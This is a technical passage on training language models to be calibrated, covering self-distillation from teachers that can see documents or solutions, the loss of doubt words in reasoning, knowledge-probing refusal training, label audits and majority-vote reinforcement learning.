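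Part of the improvement may come from generally lower confidence. The formula replaces each rating *P* with exp(*P*/τ) and divides by the total over all the candidates. With τ = 0.7, the setting for this model, and four alternatives, no answer can get more than about 51%, even if the model rates it at 100% and the alternatives at zero. τ was also chosen separately for each model family in preliminary runs, and judging calibration there requires labels.

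Agreement between samples can be a poor guide to correctness. In the same experiment, when Hedna and colleagues instead trained the model to state confidence that matched its agreement across ten samples, the calibration error rose to 0.432, about two and a half times that of the untrained model. The model was often consistent when it was wrong, so it learned to state high confidence in wrong answers.

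Better calibration did not make the answers more accurate, as overall accuracy changed by less than one point for all four models. It also didn't always improve the ranking. The AUC of Phi 3.5-Mini's stated confidence fell from 0.600 to 0.521. For filtering targets, the direct comparison with alternatives was the better signal, with an AUC of 0.675 on the same model. With Qwen 2.5-3B, however, the comparison was less well calibrated than the model's existing stated confidence.

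Comparing alternatives corrects for a lack of information, but not for false information. If an article gives the wrong birth year, a model that reads it will probably rate that year highly and the others low. The ratings still add up to about 1, so the wrong answer keeps its high confidence.

Some methods that appear to work without labels use them in training. *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that, once trained, needs only a question and an answer. Its training used no labels marking answers as hallucinated, but it did score each training answer by its similarity to a human-verified reference answer, so the detector cannot be built from scratch without an answer key.

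### Keeping only answers that match the closed-book answer

Another filter keeps an open-book answer only if the model also gives it from memory. The table below compares this filter with the opposite filter and with no filter, using the invented example of 1,000 questions. It assumes that the model learns to imitate the remaining targets perfectly and that its answers to the other questions don't change.

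| Targets kept | Number | Share right | Closed-book accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 75.0% | 75% |
| Only those that match the closed-book answer | 490 | 75.5% | 40% |
| Only those that differ from it | 510 | 74.5% | 75% |

The matching filter discards all 380 answers in which the document corrected the model. Accuracy stays at 40% because the student already gives every remaining answer.

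Keeping only the answers that differ gives the same accuracy as keeping all of them, with about half as many targets. GATES avoids the problem by comparing open-book answers with one another, so an answer can pass its gate even if the model never gives it from memory.

### A small labelled audit

Labels for a few hundred targets are enough to estimate how many of the rest are wrong. The trainer draws targets at random and has someone check each one against outside evidence. For an expected error rate *e* and a margin of error *d*, the number of checks needed for 95% confidence is about:

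*n* = 1.96² × *e*(1 − *e*) / *d*²

If about 5% of the targets are wrong and the trainer wants to know the rate to within 2 percentage points, the number of targets to check is *n* = 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02², or about 456. This number hardly depends on whether there are 30,000 or 3 million targets. If the error rate turns out to be 25%, the same 456 checks estimate it to within about 4 points.

The checks should cover targets from many documents. Checking all 30 targets from each of 15 documents would take 450 checks but give a poor estimate of how many documents are false, because the trainer would have sampled only 15 of them. The checker also needs a source other than the teacher's document, or the audit will measure only whether the answers are faithful to that document.

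An audit can also show whether a filter works. If answers that pass an agreement check are no more accurate in the sample than answers that fail it, the trainer should drop the check.

With 30,000 targets and a 5% error rate, about 1,500 targets are wrong, and the audit's 456 checks would find only about 23 of them. Those 23 may still share a cause, such as an unreliable website, and the trainer could then remove every target that came from it.

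## When the teacher knows more than the student

An open-book answer can be correct and still be a bad training target, because the teacher writes with the certainty its context justifies, and the student learns to write with the same certainty without that context.

A competition problem shows how this goes wrong in maths. The solver must fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits. The rows, read as three-digit numbers, must add up to 999, and the columns, read as two-digit numbers, must add up to 99. The first condition makes the two digits in every column add up to 9, which leaves 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 grids. The second makes the digits in the top row add up to 8, which leaves 45. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026), Kim, Luo and colleagues gave this problem to a model that had learned from a teacher with correct solutions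 in its context. The model went straight to 1,000 and missed the second condition. The same model after ordinary reinforcement learning kept checking its work and reached 45. A student working without the solution has more reason to double-check than a teacher that can see it.

The same could happen with a fact. Suppose a teacher has an article about a flood and writes "The flood killed 80 people", with no "probably" or "I think". If the student learns the number, its certainty is justified. But the training also teaches it to state death tolls without hedging, and it may do so for a flood it has never read about.

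Most research on this problem uses maths, and the teacher usually gets a reference solution or an earlier attempt that matched an answer key. Both depend on external labels, so the methods are not label-free. But because the teacher's context is correct, the experiments isolate the harm that conditioning on extra material can do even when the answer is right.

### The imitation gap

The imitation gap is the difference between what a teacher can do with its extra information and what a student can learn by copying the teacher. *PAST* (2026) proves that the gap can be almost total. In its example, a response is a string of *T* zeros and ones, and it is correct if all the digits are the same. The student chooses every digit at random, so it succeeds with probability 2/2^*T*, or about 0.2% for ten digits. The teacher is given the last digit of the student's string in advance and predicts that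 digit at every position, so it always succeeds when it writes its own string.

The student gets only the digits so far, which don't help predict the last one. Across cases where the student gets the same input, the teacher predicts 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The student can best match these predictions by giving each digit a 50% probability, which it already does, so training changes nothing.

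In general, a student can learn only the average of the teacher's predictions over everything the teacher might have known. When the teacher has a document, the question usually determines the relevant fact, so the student can store that fact. The solution to one maths problem helps much less with the next, and the student may mainly learn to write as directly as the teacher.

### Richer context, fewer words of doubt

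Kim and colleagues measured how the teacher's writing changes as its context includes more information. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a thinking model, which writes out long working before its answer and often tries, checks and abandons ideas. They chose 100 maths problems that it solved in one to four of eight attempts, and counted uses of ten words that often signal doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". The last column of the table is the average count divided by the average length.

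| Context | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Doubt words per answer | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Correct solution without the thinking | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| An answer the model wrote after seeing the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution with the thinking | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

Shorter answers explain most of the fall in doubt words, but their rate also fell by two-thirds.

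Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers it had written unaided and, separately, on 800 correct answers it had written while it could see the full solution. Training on the unaided answers barely changed its scores. Training on the guided answers cut its accuracy from 92.2% to 65.5% on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, and from 54.8% to 20.2% on the 2024 AIME, a hard American maths competition. The guided answers were about a sixth as long, so the model learned to leave out working steps as well as expressions of doubt.

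On-policy training, in which the student writes the answers, also hurt performance. With the full solution in the teacher's context, AIME 2024 accuracy fell by 40.7% of its starting value for the DeepSeek model, 12.1% for Qwen3-8B and 45.9% for Qwen3-1.7B. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers raised the DeepSeek model's score slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%. Self-distillation also lowered the model's average entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, from 0.378 to 0.248, so it changed more than the model's wording.

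Kim and colleagues tested whether losing the doubt words causes some of the damage by penalizing those ten words during reinforcement learning. Accuracy fell, though by less than with self-distillation. This is good evidence that expressing doubt helps the model solve problems, although the penalty also shortened its answers.

### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

In some other subjects, the same training makes answers shorter and more accurate. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to task coverage, the range of problems the model has to handle. A chemistry set on which self-distillation worked well has 2,400 questions of only six main types, and the test questions come from the same types. A coding set with good results uses the same 131 problems for training and testing. The maths training set, by contrast, has 14,000 varied problems, and the tests use different ones.

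One experiment tested this by training Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode switched off, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 maths problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on the training problems and made answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind reinforcement learning. On new problems from AIME 2024 and MATH500, smaller training sets reduced accuracy more, and even the full training set left the model below its starting accuracy.

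A model can apparently drop its doubts safely when the next question closely resembles its training questions. Some results on new problems were also good. On the 2023 AMC, an easier competition, the Qwen model improved from 67% to 73% while its answers became about half as long.

### Longer thinking, larger losses

In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five thinking models with full reference solutions in the teacher's context. The table gives average accuracy on three math competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025).

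| Model | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% | −17% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% | −10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% | −9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% | −5% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% | −1% |

Each competition has only 30 problems. Robert and Qader (2026) warn in *One Symptom, Three Levers* that on tests this small, one question can move a score by more than three points, and two runs with different random draws can differ by as much as fifteen. Kaur and colleagues reduced this noise by averaging 16 attempts per problem. They also repeated the training with three random seeds, and every run scored below the original model. The larger drops are probably real, but OLMo's loss of 0.8 points is too small to conclude much from.

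Showing the teacher the solution seems to cause the harm, not on-policy training itself. When Qwen3-1.7B learned from the larger Qwen3-8B and the teacher did not see a solution, the student's average rose from 37.2% to 39.2%. When the teacher saw the solution, the student's average fell to 35.0%.

The loss grew with the amount of information the teacher received, and was smaller when the teacher saw only the final answer than when it saw the full solution. It also depended on how many tokens the student could use. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, students whose teacher saw the full solution did about as well as before training or better, because more of their answers fitted within the limit. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, the original models used the extra tokens to improve, while the trained students stopped earlier and gained less.

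Kaur and colleagues looked for the cause in the teacher's scores for individual words. In one correct attempt, the teacher, which had the solution, gave the word "but" about 1/330,000 of the probability that the student did. After training, students used fewer words for checking, backtracking and hedging, even per 1,000 tokens. The drops were modest. Hedging words, for example, fell from 3.79 to 3.62 per 1,000 tokens. Kaur and colleagues don't claim that these drops caused the lower accuracy.

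Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, found the same pressure against words such as "wait" in training that raised accuracy and in training that lowered it. Relaxing the loss at those words hardly changed how often students used them. Removing doubt can hurt, as the penalty experiment by Kim and colleagues shows, but it may be only part of what goes wrong.

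### Why instruction-tuned and thinking models differ

Instruction-tuned models, which answer without a separate stretch of thinking, seem to lose less. Kaur and colleagues looked at "forks", positions in an answer where every possible next token has a probability below 25%. Putting the full solution in the teacher's context cut the typical share of positions that were forks from 8.3% to 3.5% in a thinking model, but the share stayed near 6% in an instruction-tuned model. The solution therefore removes many of the choices a thinking model would have explored, while an instruction-tuned model has less exploration to lose.

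The accuracy results are less clear. After training on a number puzzle, two instruction-tuned models each gained only 0.6 points, while one thinking model lost 1.1 and another gained 1.6. Kim and colleagues also found that self-distillation on maths lowered the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. How much a model relies on writing out its doubts before training may matter more than whether it is an instruction-tuned or a thinking model.

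Some of the best published results also mix the two modes. Qwen3 models can turn thinking on or off, and several studies turn it on for the teacher and off for the student's training answers, which gives the teacher an advantage even without a solution. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, compared such teachers with and without the solution. After 100 training steps, students tested with thinking off did better if their teacher had not seen the solution, by 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points for the 1.7-, 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, though the 1.4-point gap was within the margin of error.

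Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they tested Qwen3-1.7B with thinking on. The model gained 1.8 points from a teacher with no reference, 1.7 from a teacher with the answer to a different problem, and 3.1 from a teacher with a polished correct solution. The advantage of the polished solution over no reference was not significant after they corrected for testing six kinds of context. When the student wrote thinking answers during training instead of direct ones, its scores fell instead of rising. But those answers were also longer, and the teacher scored only their openings, so thinking mode may not fully explain the losses.

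### Which kinds of context help

Giving the teacher more detail doesn't reliably produce a better student. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers shown a full solution, three short hints, or only the final answer. The teachers had thinking on, and the students trained with it off. The table gives average accuracy on the three competitions Kaur and colleagues used.

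| Teacher's context | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, for comparison | 35.9% | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| Full solution | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Name of a suitable method | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| General way to view the problem | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Type of problem | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Final answer only | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |

The two larger models learned slightly more from the best hints than from full solutions, while the smallest did best with full solutions. For each competition, Tian and colleagues reported the best of eight saved versions of the trained model, which exaggerates the gains over the untrained model. The comparison between contexts is fairer because they did this for every context.

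The teacher's context can matter even less with a different loss. In *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026), the teacher saw the answer alone, the answer with correct reasoning, or the answer with unreliable reasoning from another model. Qwen3-4B's scores on each competition differed by at most 0.5 points across the three.

*Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tested 16 kinds of context on tasks where a model acts in several steps. The useful contexts produced a strong correction where the student had made a mistake. How much a context helped the teacher solve the task poorly predicted whether it was useful. Choosing contexts by the reverse KL divergence between teacher and student could favour misleading ones.

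### After the student has gone wrong

In on-policy training, the teacher often has to score an attempt that already contains an error. Qiu and Agarwal took 50 flawed attempts per model size, cut each one off just after the error, and had the teacher continue. The teacher reached a valid solution 74.5% to 88.5% of the time with the solution in its context, and 48.5% to 66.0% of the time without it.

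But a teacher can recover by following the solution without noticing what went wrong. In a separate test, Qiu and Agarwal asked the teacher whether the work so far was correct. Even with the solution, it flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the attempts that contained an error. During training it has less chance to find errors, because it only assigns probabilities to the student's tokens. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) cites earlier research showing that locating a mistake can require written reasoning.

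In most of Qiu and Agarwal's tests, the average gap between the teacher's and student's scores was about as large on correct attempts as on incorrect ones. So although the teacher can bring its own writing back to the right answer, its scores are a poor guide to where the student went wrong.

### Remedies

Researchers have tried changing the teacher's context, its targets and the student's training answers. The table gives the measured effect of several remedies.

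| Remedy | Effect |
|---|---|
| Tell the teacher to express more uncertainty (Kim and colleagues) | Doubt words rose from 8.8 to 31.4 per answer, still far below 182.5 without the solution, and students still lost a lot of accuracy |
| Remove the thinking from the teacher's solution (Kim and colleagues) | The loss shrank, but the students stayed below the original model |
| Turn thinking off during training and on for the test (Kaur and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B scored 59.0%, against 53.2% with thinking on throughout and 59.1% before training |
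| Train only on verified corrections of mistakes (Qiu and Agarwal) | Scores fell 7.3 points below the original at 4 billion parameters and 2.4 points below at 8 billion |
| Purified OPSD (Qiu and Agarwal) | Scores ended 0.7 to 1.9 points above the original, against 1.9 to 3.6 points below it with the standard method |

Purified OPSD gives less weight to predictions that come from the solution alone and keeps the target close to what the original model predicts from the problem. It has the best results in the table because it improved models trained with thinking turned on. It also worked outside the Qwen family. OLMo-3-7B-Think rose from 55.8% before training to 58.5% with Purified OPSD, but fell to 52.4% with unmodified targets. The method still needs a solution for every training problem.

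*Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) lists other proposals, such as adjusting how much of the solution the teacher sees or training only on identified reasoning errors. Keeping the teacher fixed also helps. Kim and colleagues found that updating the teacher even slowly made the losses larger, because the increasingly confident student helped shape each new teacher.

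When a model states its confidence as a number, a trainer can correct the target directly. In *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026), the teacher's context typically contains a confidence of 1.0, which the method replaces with the student's own success rate. A student that succeeds in three out of ten attempts would learn to state 30%. But measuring the success rate requires marking the attempts, so this remedy also depends on external labels.

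### Facts from documents

There seems to be no direct test of whether distilling documents into a model removes doubt in the same way. Cho and colleagues, Talaei and colleagues, and Stein and colleagues trained students on document-based answers, but they report the students' accuracy and not how much doubt the students expressed. Kaur and colleagues tested only maths and did not test teaching a model new knowledge. The claim that document distillation suppresses justified doubt is therefore an inference.

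The main reason to think a student could pick up the teacher's flat, certain tone is that students readily copy wording that makes sense only with the teacher's context. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), students that saw only a maths question wrote phrases such as "the given solution". Students trained by Shenfeld and colleagues likewise referred to a text they could not see.

However, the damage to accuracy should be smaller than in maths, because a short factual answer contains little working to lose, and if the student has learned the fact, its certainty is justified. The greater risk is that the student will guess at facts it did not learn, in the confident tone it picked up from the documents.

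A trainer could test this by distilling half of a set of articles and asking the model, before and after training, about the events in the other half. If the model expressed less doubt after training but answered no more questions correctly, it would have learned the teacher's certainty without the knowledge behind it.

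## Grading closed-book answers against open-book ones

An open-book answer can also serve as an answer key. The model answers from memory, and a trainer grades each answer against the document or against the answer the model gave when it could read the document. Training then teaches the model to state confidence that matches how often its answers are graded correct, or to decline questions it tends to get wrong.

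One model dates Australia's first prime ministerial election to 1977 from memory and to 1901 with retrieved text. Distillation would train it to answer 1901. Grading instead marks 1977 as wrong and trains the model to say it doesn't know or to give its answer with low confidence. The model learns nothing about Australia, but it misleads fewer people. Because the grades reflect what the model can do without the document, this training should avoid the unjustified confidence that a student picks up by imitating its teacher.

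### Knowledge probing in Llama 3

Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes a version of this called knowledge probing:

1. Take a passage from the model's pretraining data, the text it first learned from.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about the passage.
3. Have it answer the question several times.
4. Have it judge whether each answer is correct, using the passage as the reference.
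5. Have it judge whether each answer is informative.
6. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, have it write a refusal to use in training.

The stated aim of this stage of training is to teach a model to "know what it knows" without adding knowledge. Step 5 presumably separates false claims from vague replies, which do less harm. A question that the model sometimes gets right produces no refusal, because the model's answers are not consistently wrong.

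Llama 3 grades its own answers here, but it can see the passage, so it has better evidence than a model rating an answer from memory. The weakness is that the passage comes from the model's own training data. If the passage is false, the model may have learned the error from it, and the check will then mark that error as correct. A model that learned the truth elsewhere would fail the check and might learn to refuse the question. Meta acknowledges that pretraining data is not always correct, and it collected a limited set of labelled examples on sensitive topics where false or contradictory statements are common.

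### The cost of declining

In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) ran knowledge probing on several models as a baseline for their own method. They graded answers against the answer key of TriviaQA, a trivia question set, so the results show how the training works when the key is mostly right. The rest of each model's responses are refusals.

| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
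|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.0% → 64.3% | 22.0% → 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1% → 52.9% | 32.2% → 7.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9% → 70.2% | 14.8% → 9.5% |

Training reduced both wrong and right answers in every case. Even with a good answer key, a model learns only roughly which questions to decline. Llama lost almost two right answers for every wrong one it avoided. If a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and a refusal 0, training raised Qwen's score from 34.9 to 45.0 and lowered Llama's from 65.1 to 60.7.

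The paper's own method, VeriFY, loses fewer right answers. It trains the model to answer a question, write a related question and answer it, and then answer the original question again. The model declines to answer if its first and last answers conflict. Gemma-2-9B was right on 74.7% of questions and wrong on 10.0% after the most cautious version of this training. That version computes the loss only on the text after the last false statement in each example, so that the model does not learn its own mistakes.

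There is some evidence that this precaution is needed. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) tracks a model's scores on false facts that the model made up during training. The scores generally rose after the model had produced the false facts, but they also rose for ones it had not yet produced, so repetition can't explain the whole increase.

Refusals also discard partial knowledge. In *FinCutBench* (2026), a test of financial knowledge, GPT-6 Astra got 53.8% of questions about January to September 2026 right when it had to choose one of four options. When it could answer "I don't know", it did so 96.4% of the time. It got 98.4% of the remaining questions right, or 3.5% of all the questions. A user would have learned much more from a stated confidence of 54% than from a refusal, which is a good reason to train a model to state its confidence where the user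 can use a number.

Other methods use the grades as a reward. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a separate 32-billion-parameter model checks closed-book responses for contradictions with retrieved documents, and reinforcement learning penalizes them. This reduced false answers more than ordinary fine-tuning or DPO on well-supported responses. An 8-billion-parameter model initially answered 60.6% of short questions wrongly, and fine-tuning lowered that rate by only 0.4 percentage points and DPO by 3.4. However, the check can miss invented details that the documents don't mention, because it only looks for contradictions.

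### Marking errors in the 1,000-question example

In the invented example of 1,000 questions, the model answers 400 correctly from memory. Suppose a trainer marks each closed-book answer as correct if it matches the model's open-book answer.

| Closed-book answer | Open-book answer | Questions | Mark | Is the mark correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 370 | Right | Yes |
| Wrong | Right | 380 | Wrong | Yes |
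| Right | Wrong | 30 | Wrong | No |
| Wrong | Wrong, same answer | 120 | Right | No |
| Wrong | Wrong, different answer | 100 | Wrong | Yes |

The key marks 370 + 120 = 490 answers as right. A model fitted to it would claim 49% confidence on average at a true accuracy of 40%. If *s* is the share of questions where both answers make the same mistake and *h* is the share where only the open-book answer is wrong, then:

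claimed accuracy − true accuracy = *s* − *h* = 12% − 3% = 9 points

The average understates the problem, because the two kinds of marking error partly cancel. The key gets 150 marks wrong, or 15%.

Suppose the model learns these marks perfectly and declines whenever it expects to be marked wrong. It answers 490 questions, 370 correctly and 120 incorrectly, and withholds 30 correct answers. This is a large improvement on the 600 wrong answers it gave before. But the 120 remaining errors all also appear in the open-book answers, and the model now gives them with full confidence because training marked each one as correct.

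Asking more questions of the same kind doesn't help, since the proportions stay the same. Reading the documents more accurately might not help much either. A random misreading rarely reproduces the mistake the model makes from memory, so it mostly adds to the 30 or the 100. The 120 come from causes that affect both answers, such as a false claim that appears in both the document and the pretraining data.

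Shared errors also remove examples of failure from the training set, and a model needs those examples to learn when to decline. *KARL* (2026) reports an extreme case. After training only on questions it already got right about 90% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B declined just 0.5% of test questions and answered 51.0% incorrectly. The method worked about as well as usual when the model initially got only about 10% of the training questions right.

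Comparing open-book and closed-book answers is safer for choosing questions. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a method, used for part of its training data, in which a small model answers each question with and without the supporting text. The developers most value questions the small model can answer only with the text, which in the example are the 380 questions in the second row. They identify these questions by automatically comparing the answers with a reference answer, so an error wastes a question but does not directly teach the model being trained false confidence.

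A modest number of external labels can correct the model's overall confidence. By checking about 440 of the answers marked right, the trainer can estimate their true accuracy of 75.5% to within about 4 points. A similar check of the answers marked wrong will show that 5.9% are right. The model is well calibrated if it then states 75.5% confidence in the first group and 5.9% in the second, for an average of 40%. It still can't distinguish the 120 shared errors from the 370 correct answers. To do that, it needs labels that teach it which questions lead to shared errors.

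### Adding 1,000 labelled questions

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, tested how many labels this takes. Their method, EliCal, has two stages. The first uses no correctness labels and no documents:

1. The model answers each of about 568,000 questions once with its most probable answer and 20 more times at random.
2. Its confidence in a question is the share of the 20 answers that mean the same as the first one.
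3. A small added network learns to predict this share from the question alone, before the model answers.

In the second stage, the added network trains further on 1,000 questions with an answer key. It now learns to predict the share of the 20 answers that are correct. The original model's weights stay fixed, so the method is meant to improve the model's confidence without changing its answers.

The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's AUC, which measures how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The average covers five question sets, including 2Wiki, whose questions require combining several facts, and TriviaQA.

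| Training | Labelled questions | Average | TriviaQA | 2Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | 0 | 0.712 | 0.862 | 0.544 |
| Labels only | 1,000 | 0.734 | 0.688 | 0.762 |
| Agreement, then labels | 1,000 | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.821 |
| Agreement, then labels | About 568,000 | 0.865 | 0.891 | 0.842 |

Asking the untrained model for its confidence gave an average of 0.672. The label-free first stage added 0.040, and the 1,000 labels added another 0.132. The first stage learns from agreement between samples and does not improve on that signal, since counting agreement across 20 new samples gave 0.736, but the trained model no longer needs the samples. Using two samples per question instead of 20 in the first stage made almost no difference.

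The labels helped most where the model's agreement with itself was misleading. They added 0.277 on 2Wiki, where agreement was close to useless, but only 0.013 on TriviaQA, where it was already a good guide. The gains carried over to five other sets of questions, where the average AUC rose from 0.697 to 0.845.

AUC measures ranking, not calibration. Producing the 1,000 labels also took more than 1,000 checks, because a larger model compared all 20 answers to each question with the key.

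Kale (2027), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, measured calibration directly with a similar number of labels. He trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's activations whether its answer was correct, using 1,800 labelled examples per subject area, 1,080 of them for training. On factual and logic questions, the probes' calibration error was about half that of the confidence the model stated in words. In mathematics, the error was only 0.01 lower with probes applied before the model answered and 0.06 lower with probes applied afterwards.

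### Having read a fact and knowing it

Knowledge probing treats a fact as unknown if the model keeps getting it wrong. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, instead ask whether the model's pretraining data contained the answer. They used the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, whose training data is public. For each TriviaQA question, they searched that data first for documents containing both the answer and the question's key terms, then for passages with a similar meaning. They then used Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether any of the documents gave the answer. Its judgments agreed with those of human judges 82.8% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 89.5% of the time.

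An earlier rule classed a question as unanswerable unless the model got it right every time. Kusuma and colleagues found that the training data contained the answer to 94.7% of the questions this rule excluded. The share was the same for their whole test set (10,672 of 11,266 questions), so failing a question seems to provide almost no evidence of whether the model had read the answer.

But a model can't necessarily recall a fact it has read, as the experiment with fictional capitals showed. A model trained to answer every question covered by its data would have to guess at many of them. The model's own record of right and wrong answers is therefore a better guide than the data search to when it should decline. The data search is useful for showing which failures further training might fix.

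Their results support this distinction. They scored models by combining how often the answers they gave were right with how many answerable questions they got right. Pythia scored 30.8 with a prompt that allowed it to say "I don't know". Three kinds of training with labels from the data search raised this only to about 40. Retrieving text from the pretraining data at answer time had the same effect without training, and adding two trained components to the retrieval raised the score to 58.6. So Pythia gained most from seeing the text again, which makes it an open-book system. The data search also needs the correct answer to find the right documents, so the method still requires an answer key.

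### When the model's knowledge changes

A model's confidence can go out of date when it learns new facts. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, tested this on saved versions of three open models from different points in pretraining. They compared three sources of confidence:

- Self-consistency uses the total probability of the model's most likely answer, counting different wordings together, and needs no labels.
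- Non-oracle training teaches earlier versions to state their confidence, using answers marked against a key, and then tests the result on later versions.
- Oracle training does the same with marked answers from the later versions themselves.

They tested each method on all the questions and on a contrast set of questions that one later version got right and another got wrong. A confidence based only on how hard a question looks can't explain why one version succeeds and the other fails. Each cell gives the AUC on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, first for all questions and then for the contrast set.

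| Model | Self-consistency | Non-oracle training | Oracle training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.873 / 0.741 | 0.871 / 0.821 | 0.888 / 0.855 |
| Marin 8B | 0.886 / 0.760 | 0.834 / 0.759 | 0.890 / 0.825 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.893 / 0.754 | 0.860 / 0.757 | 0.894 / 0.840 |

Self-consistency did nearly as well as training with up-to-date labels over all questions, but clearly worse on the contrast set. For Marin, always assuming that the later version was right scored 0.735 on that set, and self-consistency and non-oracle training barely improved on that score.

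A good score over all questions can therefore be misleading. On TriviaQA, copying an earlier version's confidence gave an AUC of 0.83 to 0.85 over all questions, because the later version can recall most of the facts the earlier one could. On the contrast set, copying gave an AUC of 0.5, which is chance level.

The trained methods used 5,000 labelled questions from each of two sets. When Wang and colleagues tested the trained models on biomedical questions instead, most of the advantage of oracle training disappeared. The labels probably need to come from questions on the same subject the model will be asked about.

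Distilling documents can change a model's knowledge far more abruptly than pretraining, as it did with the 2025 disasters. If a trainer had already taught that model to decline questions about those disasters, it might have kept declining them after learning the answers. Distilling the documents first and then grading the model with fresh labels is safer.

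## Majority-vote training: accuracy or only confidence

When a trainer has no documents and no answer key, the model's own answers can still supply a target. Majority-vote training takes the answer the model gives most often and rewards the model for repeating it. Where GATES used agreement to decide which questions to train on, here agreement is the whole reward. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, use this procedure:

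1. Take a small batch of questions and sample several answers to each. They used 16 questions and 32 answers.
2. Take the most frequent final answer to each question as its target.
3. Give every sampled answer a reward of 1 if it matches the target and 0 if it does not.
4. Adjust the weights to make the rewarded answers more likely.
5. Repeat with new questions and the updated model, so that the targets change as the model changes.

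Majority-vote training suits maths because a program can extract and compare short final answers. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, applies it to the test questions without using the correct answers.

Majority-vote training raises a model's confidence by design, if confidence means how often the model repeats an answer. Whether it also raises accuracy is harder to establish.

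### Why the vote might only sharpen

Suppose a model is asked when Australia elected its first prime minister, and it answers 1977 in 40% of samples, 1901 in 30% and other years in the rest. With enough samples the target will be 1977, and training will make that answer more common, because the procedure has no way to detect that 1901 is correct.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out how fast this happens. Their analysis includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour. If the majority answer has probability *p* and the trainer optimizes fully for one vote, its new probability is:

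*p* × e^(1/β) / (*p* × e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*)

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, the probability of 1977 rises from 40% to 64%, 83% and then 93% over three rounds, while that of 1901 falls from 30% to 3.5%. A real training step moves the probabilities only part of the way.

He and colleagues prove that repeated updates push the majority answer's probability to 1, assuming that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes it more likely. These assumptions are reasonable when training on a single question. With many questions, training on some could change the majority answer to another question, which the proof doesn't cover.

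They also trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 maths problems one at a time. They rewarded answers the model found probable, which is closely related to rewarding the majority answer. On 22 of the problems, training only strengthened the model's preference for the answer it already favoured. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

Majority voting gives the worst training targets on hard questions, where a trainer has the most to gain. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty. When the majority is wrong, the few correct samples get no reward, so training makes them even rarer.

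### Three ways to measure accuracy

Single-sample accuracy is how often one sampled answer is right. Majority accuracy is how often the most frequent answer among many samples is right. Held-out accuracy is either of these measured on questions not used in training.

The choice of accuracy measure matters because majority-vote training can raise single-sample accuracy, the usual measure, without changing which answers are most frequent. Suppose a model is sampled many times on each of 100 questions. On 60 of them, the right answer makes up half the samples and is the most frequent. On the other 40, it makes up a tenth of the samples, and a wrong answer is more frequent. Single-sample accuracy is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%. If training makes the model always give its most frequent answer, single-sample accuracy rises to 60%. Majority accuracy stays at 60% because the most frequent answer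 is still wrong on the same 40 questions.

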